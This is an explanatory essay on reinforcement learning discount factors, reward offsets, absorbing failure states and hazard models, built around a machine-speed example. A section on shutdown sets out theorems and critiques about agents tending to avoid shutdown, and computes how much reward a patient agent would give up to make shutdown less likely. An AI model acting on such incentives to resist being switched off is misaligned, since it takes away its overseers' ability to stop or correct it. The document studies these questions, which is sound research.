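Adding a constant to every reward from the working machine can change which speed is optimal. At γ = 0.99, normal speed is optimal. Subtracting 0.9 from each of these rewards leaves the gain from high speed at 1 but cuts r from 1 to 0.1. The expected loss from a fast step then falls from 4.95 to 0.495, so high speed becomes optimal. If the broken machine also yielded −0.9 at every step, normal speed would be optimal again. A single penalty of 90 on breaking would have the same effect at γ = 0.99, but the required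 penalty, 0.9/(1−γ), changes with γ. The bonus for staying upright in simulated walking tasks is a positive constant of this kind.

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the episode ends in success. An agent on a grid receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. Subtracting the average reward of −1 makes every reward zero, so all policies become equally good. Adding slightly more than 1 to each reward would make it best never to reach the goal.

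Even in a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward can affect how well an agent learns. Naik and colleagues tested this on a task in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs for a group of servers. They added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to all rewards. The best policy was the same in every version, but Q-learning, a standard algorithm, behaved very differently across them. When the algorithm first subtracted a running estimate of the average reward from each reward, the differences largely disappeared. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports average gains of 9% to 158% from the same technique in simulated robot tasks.

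Human trainers can unintentionally add a constant to the reward. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied agents rewarded only by people pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more positive reward than negative. If the task ends at a goal, this positive bias gives the agent a reason not to finish. At γ = 0.99, walking in a circle for an average reward of 0.5 per step is worth about 50, which can be more than the agent would get by reaching the goal.

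Knox and Stone tested this on a task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They built 19 models of human reward, each from a different trainer's feedback, and had a learning algorithm maximise each one at various discount factors. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at γ = 1 all of them did. The trainers had originally worked with agents that considered only immediate reward, so this test may exaggerate the problem. But success also declined as γ rose in a second experiment, in which people trained agents in a maze at the discount factor being tested.

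The decline largely disappeared when the researchers returned the agent to the start each time it reached the goal. Agents then did well at every tested γ below 1, because reaching the goal no longer cut off their rewards. Making all rewards negative would also have stopped the circling, but Knox and Stone reject that remedy because it suits only tasks in which every ending is a goal. If some endings are failures, negative rewards make those attractive too.

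Making a task endless can change the best policy in other ways. Georgiev and colleagues compare reaching a goal once at the lowest total cost with reaching it repeatedly at the lowest average cost per step. Suppose one route takes 10 steps and costs 10, another takes 5 steps and costs 12, and each arrival gives a bonus of 20. The first route is better for a single trip, but the second is better for endless repetition because it yields a net 1.6 per step instead of 1.

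A similar ambiguity arises when a program infers rewards from human preferences, as in the training of many chatbots. People compare two short stretches of behaviour, and the program fits rewards to their choices. If both stretches have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every reward raises both totals equally, so the comparisons cannot determine the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that such errors can change the best policy when behaviour can loop or end. An accidental positive constant can make an agent circle forever, and a negative one can make it end the task too early. The paper addresses this by including stretches that continue past the end of the task with zero reward, which gives the program a fixed reference point for the other rewards.

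### How caution changes with the discount factor

The table compares the main cases, using the same numbers as the examples. Caution here means reluctance to enter the failure state or risk entering it.

| Structure of the choice | Caution as γ rises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gain lasts one step, failure ends a positive reward | Rises | The agent gives up high speed above γ = 0.952 |
| Cost comes once, expected gain lasts | Falls | The agent accepts the rebuild above γ = 0.909 |
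| Gain and loss both last, no initial cost | Stays level | The break-even risk of a free rebuild is 50% at every γ |
| Gain lasts one step, failure brings only a fixed penalty | Stays almost level | With g = 0.5 and K = 100, the break-even risk is 0.56% at γ = 0.9 and 0.50% at γ = 0.999 |
| Gain lasts, but so does a new danger | Falls, then rises | The agent accepts the conversion only between about γ = 0.72 and γ = 0.94 |
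| Every step costs 1, failure brings a fixed penalty | Falls | A penalty of 50 stops deterring the agent above γ = 0.98 |

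## What happens to caution as the discount factor approaches one?

The smaller the chance that high speed breaks the machine, the closer to 1 the discount factor has to be before the agent gives up high speed.

### The critical discount factor

Without a failure penalty, normal speed is at least as good as high speed when g ≤ γpr/(1−γ). Solving for γ gives the critical discount factor:

γ* = (g/r) / (g/r + p)

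The agent runs the machine at high speed if its discount factor is below γ* and at normal speed if it is above γ*. The table uses a gain of half the normal reward, g/r = 0.5.

| Chance of breaking per fast step, p | Critical discount factor, γ* | Effective horizon at γ* | Average life of the machine at high speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.833 | 6 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 51 steps | 100 steps |
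| 0.001 | 0.998 | 501 steps | 1,000 steps |
| 0.0001 | 0.9998 | 5,001 steps | 10,000 steps |

The effective horizon at γ* is 1 + g/(pr) steps. If running at high speed increases the reward by 50%, the agent becomes cautious once its effective horizon exceeds about half the machine's expected lifetime at that speed.

No fixed discount factor below 1 makes the agent cautious in every environment, because the agent always accepts a small enough risk. At γ = 0.99, it refuses a 1% risk of failure per step but accepts a 0.1% risk, for which the discounted return is 136 at high speed and 100 at normal speed. At that risk, 5,000 steps at high speed earn an average of about 1,490 without discounting, compared with 5,000 at normal speed, and the machine has less than a 1% chance of surviving. A larger gain, like a smaller risk, raises the discount factor needed for caution. With p = 0.01 and a gain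 of 100 times the normal reward, γ* is 0.9999.

An agent patient enough to refuse every such risk may be more careful than its designer wants. Suppose high speed doubles the reward but has a one-in-a-billion chance per step of breaking the machine. The agent gives up the extra reward once its horizon exceeds a billion steps. At one step per second, that is about 32 years, which may be longer than anyone needs the machine.

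### Blackwell optimality

In 1962 David Blackwell proved that every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy is now called Blackwell optimal. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, describe these policies as the most far-sighted. For the machine, the Blackwell-optimal policy is to run at normal speed forever for any p above zero, however small.

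Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, explain why the best policy eventually stops changing as γ approaches one. The value of a fixed policy solves a set of linear equations that contain γ, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two such ratios is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points. Because a finite MDP also has only finitely many deterministic policies, the best policy can change at only finitely many discount factors, and it stays the same above the largest of them. For the machine, the two policies have values r/(1−γ) and (r+g)/(1−γ(1−p)), which are equal only at γ*.

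As the discount factor γ rises, the best policy can switch back and forth before it settles. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, the agent can take a reward of 1 now, or take nothing now, 6 on the next step and −8 on the step after. The second option is worth 6γ − 8γ², which exceeds 1 only when γ is between 0.25 and 0.5. They also prove that, in an MDP with enough states, the best policy can alternate between two policies any number of times, at any chosen discount factors.

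The same example has a third option, worth exactly 1 at γ = 0.75 and less than 1 at every other discount factor. Taking 1 immediately is the Blackwell-optimal policy, and it is optimal at every γ from 0.5 upwards. At γ = 0.75 the third option ties with it, so an algorithm that solves the problem there might return the third option instead. Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore define the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which every optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. In this example it is 0.75.

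Blackwell's result depends on the MDP being finite. Suppose the machine has infinitely many speeds, k = 1, 2, 3, …, and speed k adds 1/k to the normal reward of 1 but breaks the machine with probability 1/k². For every γ below 1, some speed is better than normal. The best is about k = 200 at γ = 0.99 and k = 2,000 at γ = 0.999, so the optimal risk shrinks as γ approaches 1 but is never zero for γ below 1.

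### How close to one the last change can lie

Knowing the Blackwell discount factor would let a designer find a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving an ordinary discounted problem. Grand-Clément and Petrik give the first upper bound on it that needs no assumption about which states can reach which. For an MDP with S states, whose probabilities and rewards are all fractions with denominator m, they prove that it is below 1 − η, where

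η = 1 / [2N^(N/2+2) · (L+1)^N], with N = 2S − 1 and L = 2S · r∞ · m^(2S) · 4^S

Here r∞ is the largest absolute value among the numerators of the rewards. The number 1 and the last discount factor at which two policies tie are both roots of the same polynomial. The proof applies a theorem from number theory that limits how close together two different roots can be, given the polynomial's degree and the size of its coefficients.

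The bound is very loose for small problems. The machine with r = 1, g = 1 and p = 0.05 has two states, with m = 20 and r∞ = 40, so η is about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸. But the optimal policy changes for the last time at a discount factor of 0.952.

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, obtain a much tighter bound by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. They express it through the interest rate ρ = (1−γ)/γ, which approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. If the rewards are whole numbers no larger than W in size and the probabilities have the common denominator M, the last change in an MDP with n states happens at an interest rate of at least

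1 / [4W · M^(n−1) · C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋)]

where C is the binomial coefficient. For the machine this is 1/480, which puts the last change at or below γ = 0.998. The true interest rate at the change is pr/g, or 1/20.

The factor M^(n−1) can't be removed, because Allamigeon and colleagues also construct an MDP whose threshold is that extreme. Suppose it now takes five faults in a row to destroy the machine. A fast step causes a first fault with probability 1/10, each fault leads to another with probability 1/10, and otherwise the machine recovers. The machine earns its normal reward of 1 even while faulty, and a fast step adds 1. This MDP has only six states and no probability below 10%, yet high speed remains optimal until the effective horizon reaches about 100,000 steps. With nine faults in a row, the figure is about a billion. The threshold is extreme because a few moderate probabilities multiply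 into a tiny one, and only a very patient agent should give up reward to avoid such a small risk.

Allamigeon and colleagues show that even in MDPs where every action has a certain outcome, the discount factor at which the optimal policy last changes can be very close to 1. Its distance from 1 can shrink faster than any inverse power of the number of states. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simpler example. An agent can stay where it is for a small reward ε at every step, or walk H steps without reward to a place that yields 1 at every step. Staying is better whenever ε > γᴴ. With ε = 0.01, the agent starts walking only above γ = 0.9954 if the distance is 1,000 steps, and only above 0.99995 if it is 100,000.

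Setting γ just below 1 to ensure caution increases the computation required. Gaubert and colleagues note that the work needed to solve a discounted problem grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1−γ), even for the algorithms least affected by a high γ. Small errors also matter more near a threshold, where the competing policies have almost equal values. Denis shows that an agent with a high enough discount factor can still choose the wrong policy if its value estimates are slightly off. For the machine at γ = 0.96, just above the threshold, normal speed is worth 25, and a single fast step reduces that by only 0.2.

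### What average reward adds and misses

Average reward avoids the choice of a discount factor. The agent maximises its expected reward per step over an endless future:

average reward = limit, as T grows, of (expected total reward over T steps) / T

The machine's average reward is r at normal speed and zero at high speed, because at high speed it is certain to break eventually and then yields nothing. The agent therefore rejects high speed for every p above zero and every gain g, and showing this doesn't require calculating γ*. Even one fast step followed by normal speed lowers the expected average from r to (1−p)r. Every Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises average reward, so the two criteria agree here.

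The average-reward criterion is very sensitive to rare lapses. If the agent chooses high speed at random on one step in a thousand, the machine still breaks eventually and the average is still zero. At γ = 0.99, the same lapses lower the machine's value only from 100 to 99.6.

Policies that all fail eventually have the same average reward, however different their lifetimes. Suppose normal speed breaks the machine with a probability of 0.1% per step and high speed with a probability of 5%. Both policies have an average reward of zero, and so does smashing the machine immediately. Any reward the agent gains or loses in a finite time also has no effect on the average. An agent that leaves an unbreakable machine idle for a million steps before starting it has the same average as one that starts at once.

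To break such ties, one can look at the next term in the value of a policy. As Dewanto and Gallagher explain, the discounted value near γ = 1 has the form

V = (average reward)/(1−γ) + bias + terms that vanish as γ approaches 1

The bias is the total by which rewards exceed or fall short of the long-run average. If every policy has an average of zero, the bias is the expected total reward before failure. In the last example it is 1,000 for normal speed and 40 for high speed, so normal speed is better. If two policies also have the same bias, they are compared on the next term. Arthur Veinott developed this series of criteria in 1969. Gaubert and colleagues note that for an MDP with n states, a policy that is best on the first n terms is Blackwell optimal, so average reward and bias are enough for the two-state machine.

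### Shutdown as the absorbing state

Permanently switching off an agent also puts it in an absorbing state. So far, the reward function has been known and failure has been worth zero. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study what is optimal for most reward functions in a given environment. Their model assigns a reward to every state, including shutdown, so shutdown may be the best state.

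Their measure of power is the continuation value averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1−γ)/γ · E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the optimal value of state s under a randomly drawn reward function, and R(s) is the reward of s itself, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front converts the total into an amount per step. If the reward of each state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the expected value of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. Averaged over possible reward functions, shutdown therefore gives the agent 1/6 less reward per step than it could get from that state.

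Turner and colleagues define "most" in their theorems by considering every way to reassign a reward function's rewards among the states. An action is optimal for most reward functions if, whichever reward function they start from, at least as many reassignments make that action optimal as make the alternative optimal.

Suppose an agent can enter the shutdown state or any of three other states, and can stay in whichever it chooses forever. The four states have different rewards, and the agent maximises average reward, so it picks the state with the highest reward. Shutdown is best in six of the 24 ways to assign the four rewards. Whenever shutdown is best, swapping its reward with another state's makes that state best, so shutdown can't be best in a majority of the assignments. With 99 alternatives instead of three, shutdown is best in 1% of the assignments.

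Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this argument under two sets of conditions:

- For every discount factor, an action is optimal for most reward functions if its possible futures contain a copy of the other action's possible futures, with only the states relabelled. They acknowledge that few environments have symmetries this exact.
- For average reward, only the patterns of states that the agent can keep up forever need to match. Optimal policies then tend not to remain in any one given state if the agent could settle in others instead. An agent can't leave the shutdown state once it has entered it, so such policies tend to avoid it altogether.

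The paper uses the video game Pac-Man as its example, in which a ghost can catch the player and end the game. A player who stays alive can reach thousands of states in which to settle. Avoiding immediate death is therefore average-optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the usual score.

Turner and colleagues prove a weaker result for discount factors close to 1, which is that an action leading to strictly more power under average reward also does so when the discount factor is close enough to 1. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies near γ = 1 tend to seek power by accumulating resources. An action that leads to more power is also not always more likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3, but the second action is optimal with a probability of 2/3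 because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals.

Blackwell's result partly closes this gap for the narrower question of shutdown. Rewards can be reassigned among a finite set of states in only finitely many ways, and each reassignment has its own Blackwell discount factor. Above the largest of these, every discounted-optimal policy is also average-optimal, so apart from ties it avoids shutdown whenever the average-optimal policies do. But this largest value depends on the reward function, and no single γ below 1 is high enough for all reward functions, because an impatient agent might settle for a mediocre reward in the shutdown state if a better one is far away.

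A result about most reward functions also allows exceptions. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an optimal agent that, like the universal agents of Martin and colleagues, goes to the shutdown state because its reward is zero there and negative everywhere else. This is consistent with the theorems, since most reassignments of these rewards would put the zero in a different state.

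### From optimal policies to trained agents

Designers don't pick reward functions at random, so counting reassignments doesn't give the probability that a real system will avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues accept this but reply that it may still be hard to specify a reward function without harmful incentives.

A more serious objection is that trained agents may not maximise reward at all. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that agents often can't fully observe their environment. They expect their main conclusions to carry over because the field is working to bring learned policies closer to optimal ones. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a chapter intended to extend the theory to learned policies.

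That reply assumes that better training brings an agent closer to maximising its reward. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner has since argued that reward is not what trained policies optimise, which counts against applying theorems about optimal agents to trained ones. If reward only shapes an agent's behaviour during training, the agent may end up pursuing something else, or no single goal. The paper calls it an open empirical question whether the most advanced AI systems represent shutdown internally as a cost.

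Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proposed a different answer in 2023, which Thorstad (2026) restates and criticises in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They suppose that the agent learns a goal of its own that must produce optimal behaviour in the states it met during training. The agent then enters a new state, where it can shut down or continue to other unfamiliar states. Whenever shutting down is best under one goal, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state to which the agent can always return gives a second goal. Under the second goal, shutting down is not best if γ is high enough. The swap doesn't change the rewards in the training states, so both goals fit the training equally well. If all goals that fit are equally likely, and there are many states to which the agent can return, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

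Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely, because it implies that training has no influence on behaviour in unfamiliar situations, whereas current models learn general features that they apply to new cases. In Thorstad's analogy, a person who has learned not to steal comes across someone's unattended albino snake. They will probably leave it alone, even if they have never seen such a snake and could misuse it in many ways. An agent that has learned to comply with shutdown requests might likewise comply in an unfamiliar setting. The objection does not affect the mathematics, and experiments are needed to determine how well a given agent generalises in this way.

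### Patience and willingness to be shut down

Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem, which Thorstad also examines, uses no distribution over goals. It concerns an agent that can make a shutdown more or less likely. Under six assumptions about its preferences, the agent tries to cause or prevent the shutdown, depending on which outcome it prefers. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering, not about the act itself.

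The machine's formula shows how patience affects the strength of this preference. Suppose the working agent earns r per step, shutdown is worth zero, and the agent can lower the chance of a shutdown on the next step by δ, once. The most it would pay for this is

δγr/(1−γ)

With r = 1 and δ = 0.1, the most reward the agent would give up to make shutdown less likely is 0.9 at γ = 0.9, 9.9 at γ = 0.99 and 99.9 at γ = 0.999. In this model, a more patient agent is therefore less willing to be shut down whenever r is positive. With r = −1, the agent would give up the same amounts to make shutdown more likely, and for any negative r, more patience makes it more willing to be shut down.

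Thorstad's main objection to using the theorem as evidence of catastrophic risk is that a request to shut down can change what the agent expects. An urgent request to stop is evidence that continuing would do harm. Suppose the agent expected a reward of 1 per step, but after the request thinks there is a 10% chance that continuing will bring −20 per step instead. Its expected reward falls to −1.1 per step, and at γ = 0.99 it would give up as much as 10.9 in reward to raise the chance of shutdown by 10 percentage points. An agent might also care about respecting the request itself, which contradicts the assumption that interfering doesn't matter to it.

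The request gives the agent reason to expect less reward from continuing only if harm to people lowers the agent's own reward. Thorstad acknowledges that defenders of the argument could assume the agent is indifferent to such harm, but says that they would have to justify this assumption, and that an agent that doesn't always do what people want is still very different from one that ignores an urgent warning of catastrophe.

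Another approach is to train the agent to have no preference between a longer and a shorter life. Thorstad discusses work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents in small grid worlds to choose at random between the available lengths of life and to collect as many coins as possible within whichever length they had. In Thorstad's illustration, an episode lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it because it can then reach both coins, whereas one trained this way sometimes presses it and sometimes doesn't. When it doesn't, it can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward, depending on how many coins the extra steps would have brought.

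An ordinary discounting agent treats a breakdown that ends the episode the same as one followed by zero reward forever. This training makes the agent treat them differently, because it leaves the agent with no preference between episode lengths. If a breakdown ends the episode, the lost steps give the agent no reason to avoid it. If the episode continues with a broken machine, the agent compares it with an equally long episode in which the machine still works, so it has a reason to be careful.

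## Is discounting the same as a constant chance of dying?

A risk-neutral agent that discounts by γ makes the same choices as one that does not discount but dies with probability 1−γ after every step, as long as the agent's choices do not affect its chance of dying. The machine does not meet this condition, because running it at high speed makes it more likely to break.

### Why the two are equivalent

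Suppose an agent adds up its rewards without discounting. After every step, a random event moves it with probability 1−γ to an absorbing state with zero reward, whatever its state and action. The agent survives t of these events with probability γᵗ, so it collects the reward Rₜ with that probability and otherwise gets nothing. Its expected total reward is

E[R₀] + γE[R₁] + γ²E[R₂] + …

where each E[Rₜ] is the expected reward if no random event occurs. This sum is the expected discounted return. The argument holds for every policy, so both agents rank all policies in the same order.

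*Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) describes how to convert any discounted MDP into an undiscounted one by multiplying every transition probability by γ and assigning the remaining 1−γ to a new absorbing state. The new state has value zero, so the Bellman equation still contains γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′). A failure penalty K also keeps its weight. The agent reaches the broken state only if it survives the random event, so a fast step has an expected penalty of γpK in both versions.

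An agent that dies with probability 1−γ per step lives for 1/(1−γ) steps on average, so the effective horizon is also its expected lifetime.

### When choices affect the risk

Dewanto and Gallagher say that γ can represent random endings, such as someone switching off a robot or an engine failing in bad weather. They warn that a constant γ may be inaccurate if the chance of ending depends on the state or action. For example, people may well switch off a robot because of what it has just done.

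Replacing the machine's broken state with a constant discount factor would remove the reason for caution. At γ = 0.99, a step at normal speed multiplies the value of future rewards by 0.99, while a step at high speed multiplies it by 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. Always running at normal speed is worth 100, and always running at high speed is worth about 34. If a designer deletes the broken state and uses a discount factor of 0.94 for both speeds, normal speed is worth about 17 and high speed is still worth about 34, so the agent always chooses high speed. It would do so at any shared discount factor, because its choice of speed no longer affects its future.

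Tsur and Zemel make the same point about climate policy in *Endogenous Discounting and Climate Policy*. They add the hazard of an abrupt climate catastrophe to the rate at which society discounts the future. The higher rate by itself would reduce concern for later generations, but the hazard depends on greenhouse gas emissions, so policy can lower the rate again. They therefore find that emissions should stop at a finite time, so that the risk disappears in the long run.

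A discount factor that varies with the agent's choices is compatible with rational preferences. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts from seven axioms of rational choice and derives a Bellman equation whose discount factor may depend on the state and action. This factor can exceed 1 for some states and actions, as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

### An observer who can end the task

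Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model an observer, such as a passenger in a self-driving car, who tolerates some mistakes but eventually ends the trip. Each action has a cost that the agent cannot see. If the costs so far add up to C, the observer ends the task at the current step with probability

ρ(C − b) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − C))

where b measures the observer's patience. Afterwards the agent receives no reward.

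If b = 5 and each mistake carries a penalty of 2, the chance of termination with no mistakes is 0.7% per step, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.993 and an average of 149 steps before the observer intervenes. After one mistake, the chance rises to 4.7% and the average falls to 21 steps. After two, the chance is 27% and the average is below 4 steps. Each mistake lowers the discount factor for every step that follows, whereas a fast step that does not break the machine has no later consequences.

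Past costs affect the risk, so the state has to include C. With that addition, the value of an action under a given policy satisfies

Q(s, a, C) = r(s, a) + [1 − ρ(C − b)] · E[Q(s′, a′, C + c(s′, a′))]

where c(s′, a′) is the cost of the next action. The factor in square brackets is the probability of surviving the current step, and it replaces γ.

The agent has to infer the costs from the terminations. Steps without an intervention also help, because they suggest that the accumulated cost is low. Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this in a driving game that rewards overtaking. In one version, the simulated passenger disliked the car collecting coins. In another, five people stopped recorded drives in situations of "continual discomfort", and a model trained on 512 of these interventions simulated the passenger.

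The agent that used estimated survival probabilities as its discount factor scored 8.7 in the first version and 8.3 in the second. An ordinary learning algorithm with a fixed penalty for termination scored 5.9 and 7.4. Without the varying discount factor, the first agent's scores fell to 6.9 and 5.9, and its scores fell in all four other games too. In some games the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. The varying discount factor helps because it makes the agent's value estimates more accurate. It does not change which policy is best, since the observer ends the task in either case.

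Tennenholtz and colleagues describe avoiding termination and maximising reward as "aligned" because their rewards are never negative, so an agent that survives longer can collect more. But a large enough immediate reward can still justify risking termination, as it does for the machine in the last 14 steps of a 100-step task.

If the discount factor depends on the action, adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy even in an endless task. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves that when the survival probability varies, the added constant acts as a reward for survival. The paper uses this to train a simulated human body with 90 muscles to walk. The reward at each step is 1 minus the effort, and exceeding limits on quantities such as joint torque reduces the survival probability. The constant 1 gives the agent a reason to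 stay within the limits, so the training needed no separately tuned survival bonus.

### A background hazard puts a floor under acceptable risk

Suppose the machine can also break for reasons the agent cannot control, with a background hazard h per step. At normal speed it survives a step with probability 1−h, and at high speed with probability (1−h)(1−p). The background hazard is the same for both speeds, so the equivalence applies to it, and the discount factor becomes γ(1−h). The break-even risk without a failure penalty is then

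p* = g[1 − γ(1−h)] / [γ(1−h)r]

The table uses r = 1 and g = 0.5.

| γ | Break-even risk, h = 0 | Break-even risk, h = 0.01 | Effective horizon, h = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 6.1% | 9 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.51% | 1.02% | 50 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.050% | 0.56% | 91 steps |
| 0.9999 | 0.0050% | 0.51% | 99 steps |
| Limit as γ approaches 1 | 0 | 0.51% | 100 steps |

With a background hazard, the acceptable risk levels off at gh/[(1−h)r] as γ rises, here about 0.005, instead of falling towards zero. The machine lasts only 100 steps on average even at normal speed, so raising γ cannot make its future worth more than 100.

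Normal speed is then no longer Blackwell optimal for every p above zero. For example, with h = 0.01 and p = 0.001, high speed is optimal at every γ. Without discounting, the expected return is 136 at high speed and 100 at normal speed. A machine with no background hazard has the same returns at γ = 0.99, because the 1% chance of dying replaces the discount factor.

A safer environment therefore makes the agent more careful. Reducing the background hazard from 1% to 0.1% lowers the limit on acceptable risk to about a tenth of its previous value, because the agent's expected lifetime is ten times as long.

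A background hazard also weakens a failure penalty that applies to every breakdown, whatever its cause. The total loss from a breakdown is then

V + K = [r + (1−γ)K] / [1 − γ(1−h)]

With r = 1, K = 100 and h = 0.01, the penalty makes this loss 11 times as large at γ = 0.9 but only 10% larger at γ = 0.999. The machine is certain to break eventually, so running it carefully can only postpone the penalty, and a patient agent gains little from postponing it.

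### When the agent does not know the hazard

If the hazard is constant but unknown, the equivalent discount function is no longer exponential. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, build on a 1998 result by Peter Sozou. With a known hazard rate λ, the probability of surviving until time t is exp(−λt). Suppose that λ is instead drawn once, at the start, from an exponential distribution with mean k. The average probability of survival is then

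∫ (1/k) · exp(−λ/k) · exp(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

where the integral runs over all λ from zero upwards. This is hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists have observed in people, rats and pigeons. Fedus and colleagues prove that, for every policy, discounting rewards by 1/(1+kt) gives the same value as not discounting them and facing a hazard drawn from this distribution. Other distributions of the hazard lead to other discount functions.

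The hyperbolic curve falls quickly at first and then slowly. With k = 0.05, the probability of surviving 100 steps is 17%, compared with 0.7% for a known hazard rate of 0.05. Most of the survivors are in environments where the hazard is low. The expected lifetime is infinite, because the distribution includes hazards arbitrarily close to zero. In an endless task, an agent with no other reason to discount would therefore refuse any one-step gain that carried a chance of breaking the machine. Fedus and colleagues avoid infinite values by considering only tasks that end.

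Uncertainty about the background hazard can make the agent more careful. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, and the agent does not discount. With r = 1 and g = 0.5, a single fast step is worthwhile if its risk is below 0.9%. If the agent knew that the hazard was 5%, the limit would be 2.6%. The limit is lower under uncertainty because the hazard might be only 1%, which would give the machine a long future.

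The agent also becomes more careful as the machine survives, because survival is evidence of the lower hazard. If a fast step has a 0.7% risk, the best plan is to run fast for the first ten steps and then at normal speed. The universal agents that Martin, Everitt and Hutter studied instead became bolder as they survived, because the uncertain danger came from their own actions.

The best policy therefore depends on how long the agent has survived. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) uses a more general family of hazard distributions and writes the discount between two dates as the probability of surviving to the later date divided by the probability of surviving to the earlier one. With k = 0.05, a ten-step delay multiplies a reward by 0.67 at the start, but by 0.92 after 100 steps of survival.

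Fedus and colleagues' learning agent does not keep track of this. It restarts the hyperbolic curve at every step. In the example with two possible hazards, such an agent would run fast forever. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) criticise this as inconsistent over time and let the policy depend on the time step. Their agent beat the inconsistent version in 39 of 50 Atari video games, with a median improvement of 18%.

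Fedus and colleagues tested their method on a choice between paths, where path i takes i² steps and ends in a reward of i. The hazard is unknown, with k = 0.05. Paths 4 and 5 tie for best, with an expected reward of 2.22. An agent that treated the average hazard rate as certain would choose path 3, which is worth 2.07. Their method estimated the paths' values almost exactly, while no single discount factor they tried came close.

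Fedus and colleagues tested an agent with hyperbolic discounting on 19 Atari games, and it improved on a strong baseline in 14. Hyperbolic discounting itself seems to have contributed little, because an agent that learned values for many discount factors but acted on only one did nearly as well. They also acknowledge that the hazard, or chance of dying at each step, may depend on the agent's policy, in which case no fixed discount function, exponential or hyperbolic, can represent it.

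### When the agent is averse to risk

Discounting and random termination give the same expected total but different spreads around it, which matters once the agent is averse to risk. A common model of risk aversion, the entropic risk measure, values an uncertain total X at

−(1/β) · ln E[exp(−βX)]

where a larger β means stronger aversion to risk. As β approaches zero, this value approaches the ordinary expectation.

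Su and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example that has one state and no choices. The agent loses 0.2 at every step, and either the discount factor or the probability of continuing is 0.9. With discounting, the total is always −2, so β has no effect. With random termination, counting the loss on the final step, the total averages −2 but depends on how long the agent lives. Its risk-adjusted value is −2.7 at β = 0.25 and −6.1 at β = 0.5. Above β = 0.53 it is minus infinity, because the penalty for longer lives grows faster than their probability shrinks. Su and colleagues conclude that a discount factor is an inappropriate model of random termination for risk-averse agents.

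The choice of model can also change the best action. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues, 2026), a safe action yields nothing, while a risky one yields 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to an absorbing state that yields −10 at every step. At γ = 0.9, the bad state is worth −100. A risk-neutral agent takes the risky action, because the break-even probability is about 1.1%. The paper's risk-averse agent refuses it, and would accept it only if the probability were below about one in 187,000.

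Their formula keeps the agent's risk aversion the same at every step. Applying the entropic risk measure directly to the discounted return instead makes the agent's effective risk aversion fall to βγᵗ after t steps. This happens because discounting shrinks later gains and losses as seen from the start, and the agent is nearly risk-neutral about small amounts. With the same initial risk aversion as in the example (β = 0.11), the agent refuses the risky action at first but starts taking it after a little under 40 steps, although the danger has not changed. Moghimi and colleagues prove that a broad class of risk-averse agents approaches risk neutrality in this way.

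If the 0.9 is instead a probability of continuing, late losses are as large as early ones. At this level of risk aversion, the bad state has a value of minus infinity, and the agent refuses any chance of entering it, however small or late. Su and colleagues prove that, under the entropic risk measure, a task that is certain to end has an optimal policy that does not change over time if its optimal value is finite.

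Patience and risk aversion therefore need separate parameters. Moghimi and colleagues show this with an agent that can walk to one of six targets on a grid. The nearest target gives a reward of 40 or 0 with equal probability, the fourth always gives 20, and the farthest gives 40 or 30. They test three levels of risk aversion, each with exponential and hyperbolic discounting, and each of the six combinations has a different best target. Switching from exponential to hyperbolic discounting leads the risk-neutral agent to a nearer target but both risk-averse agents to a farther one.

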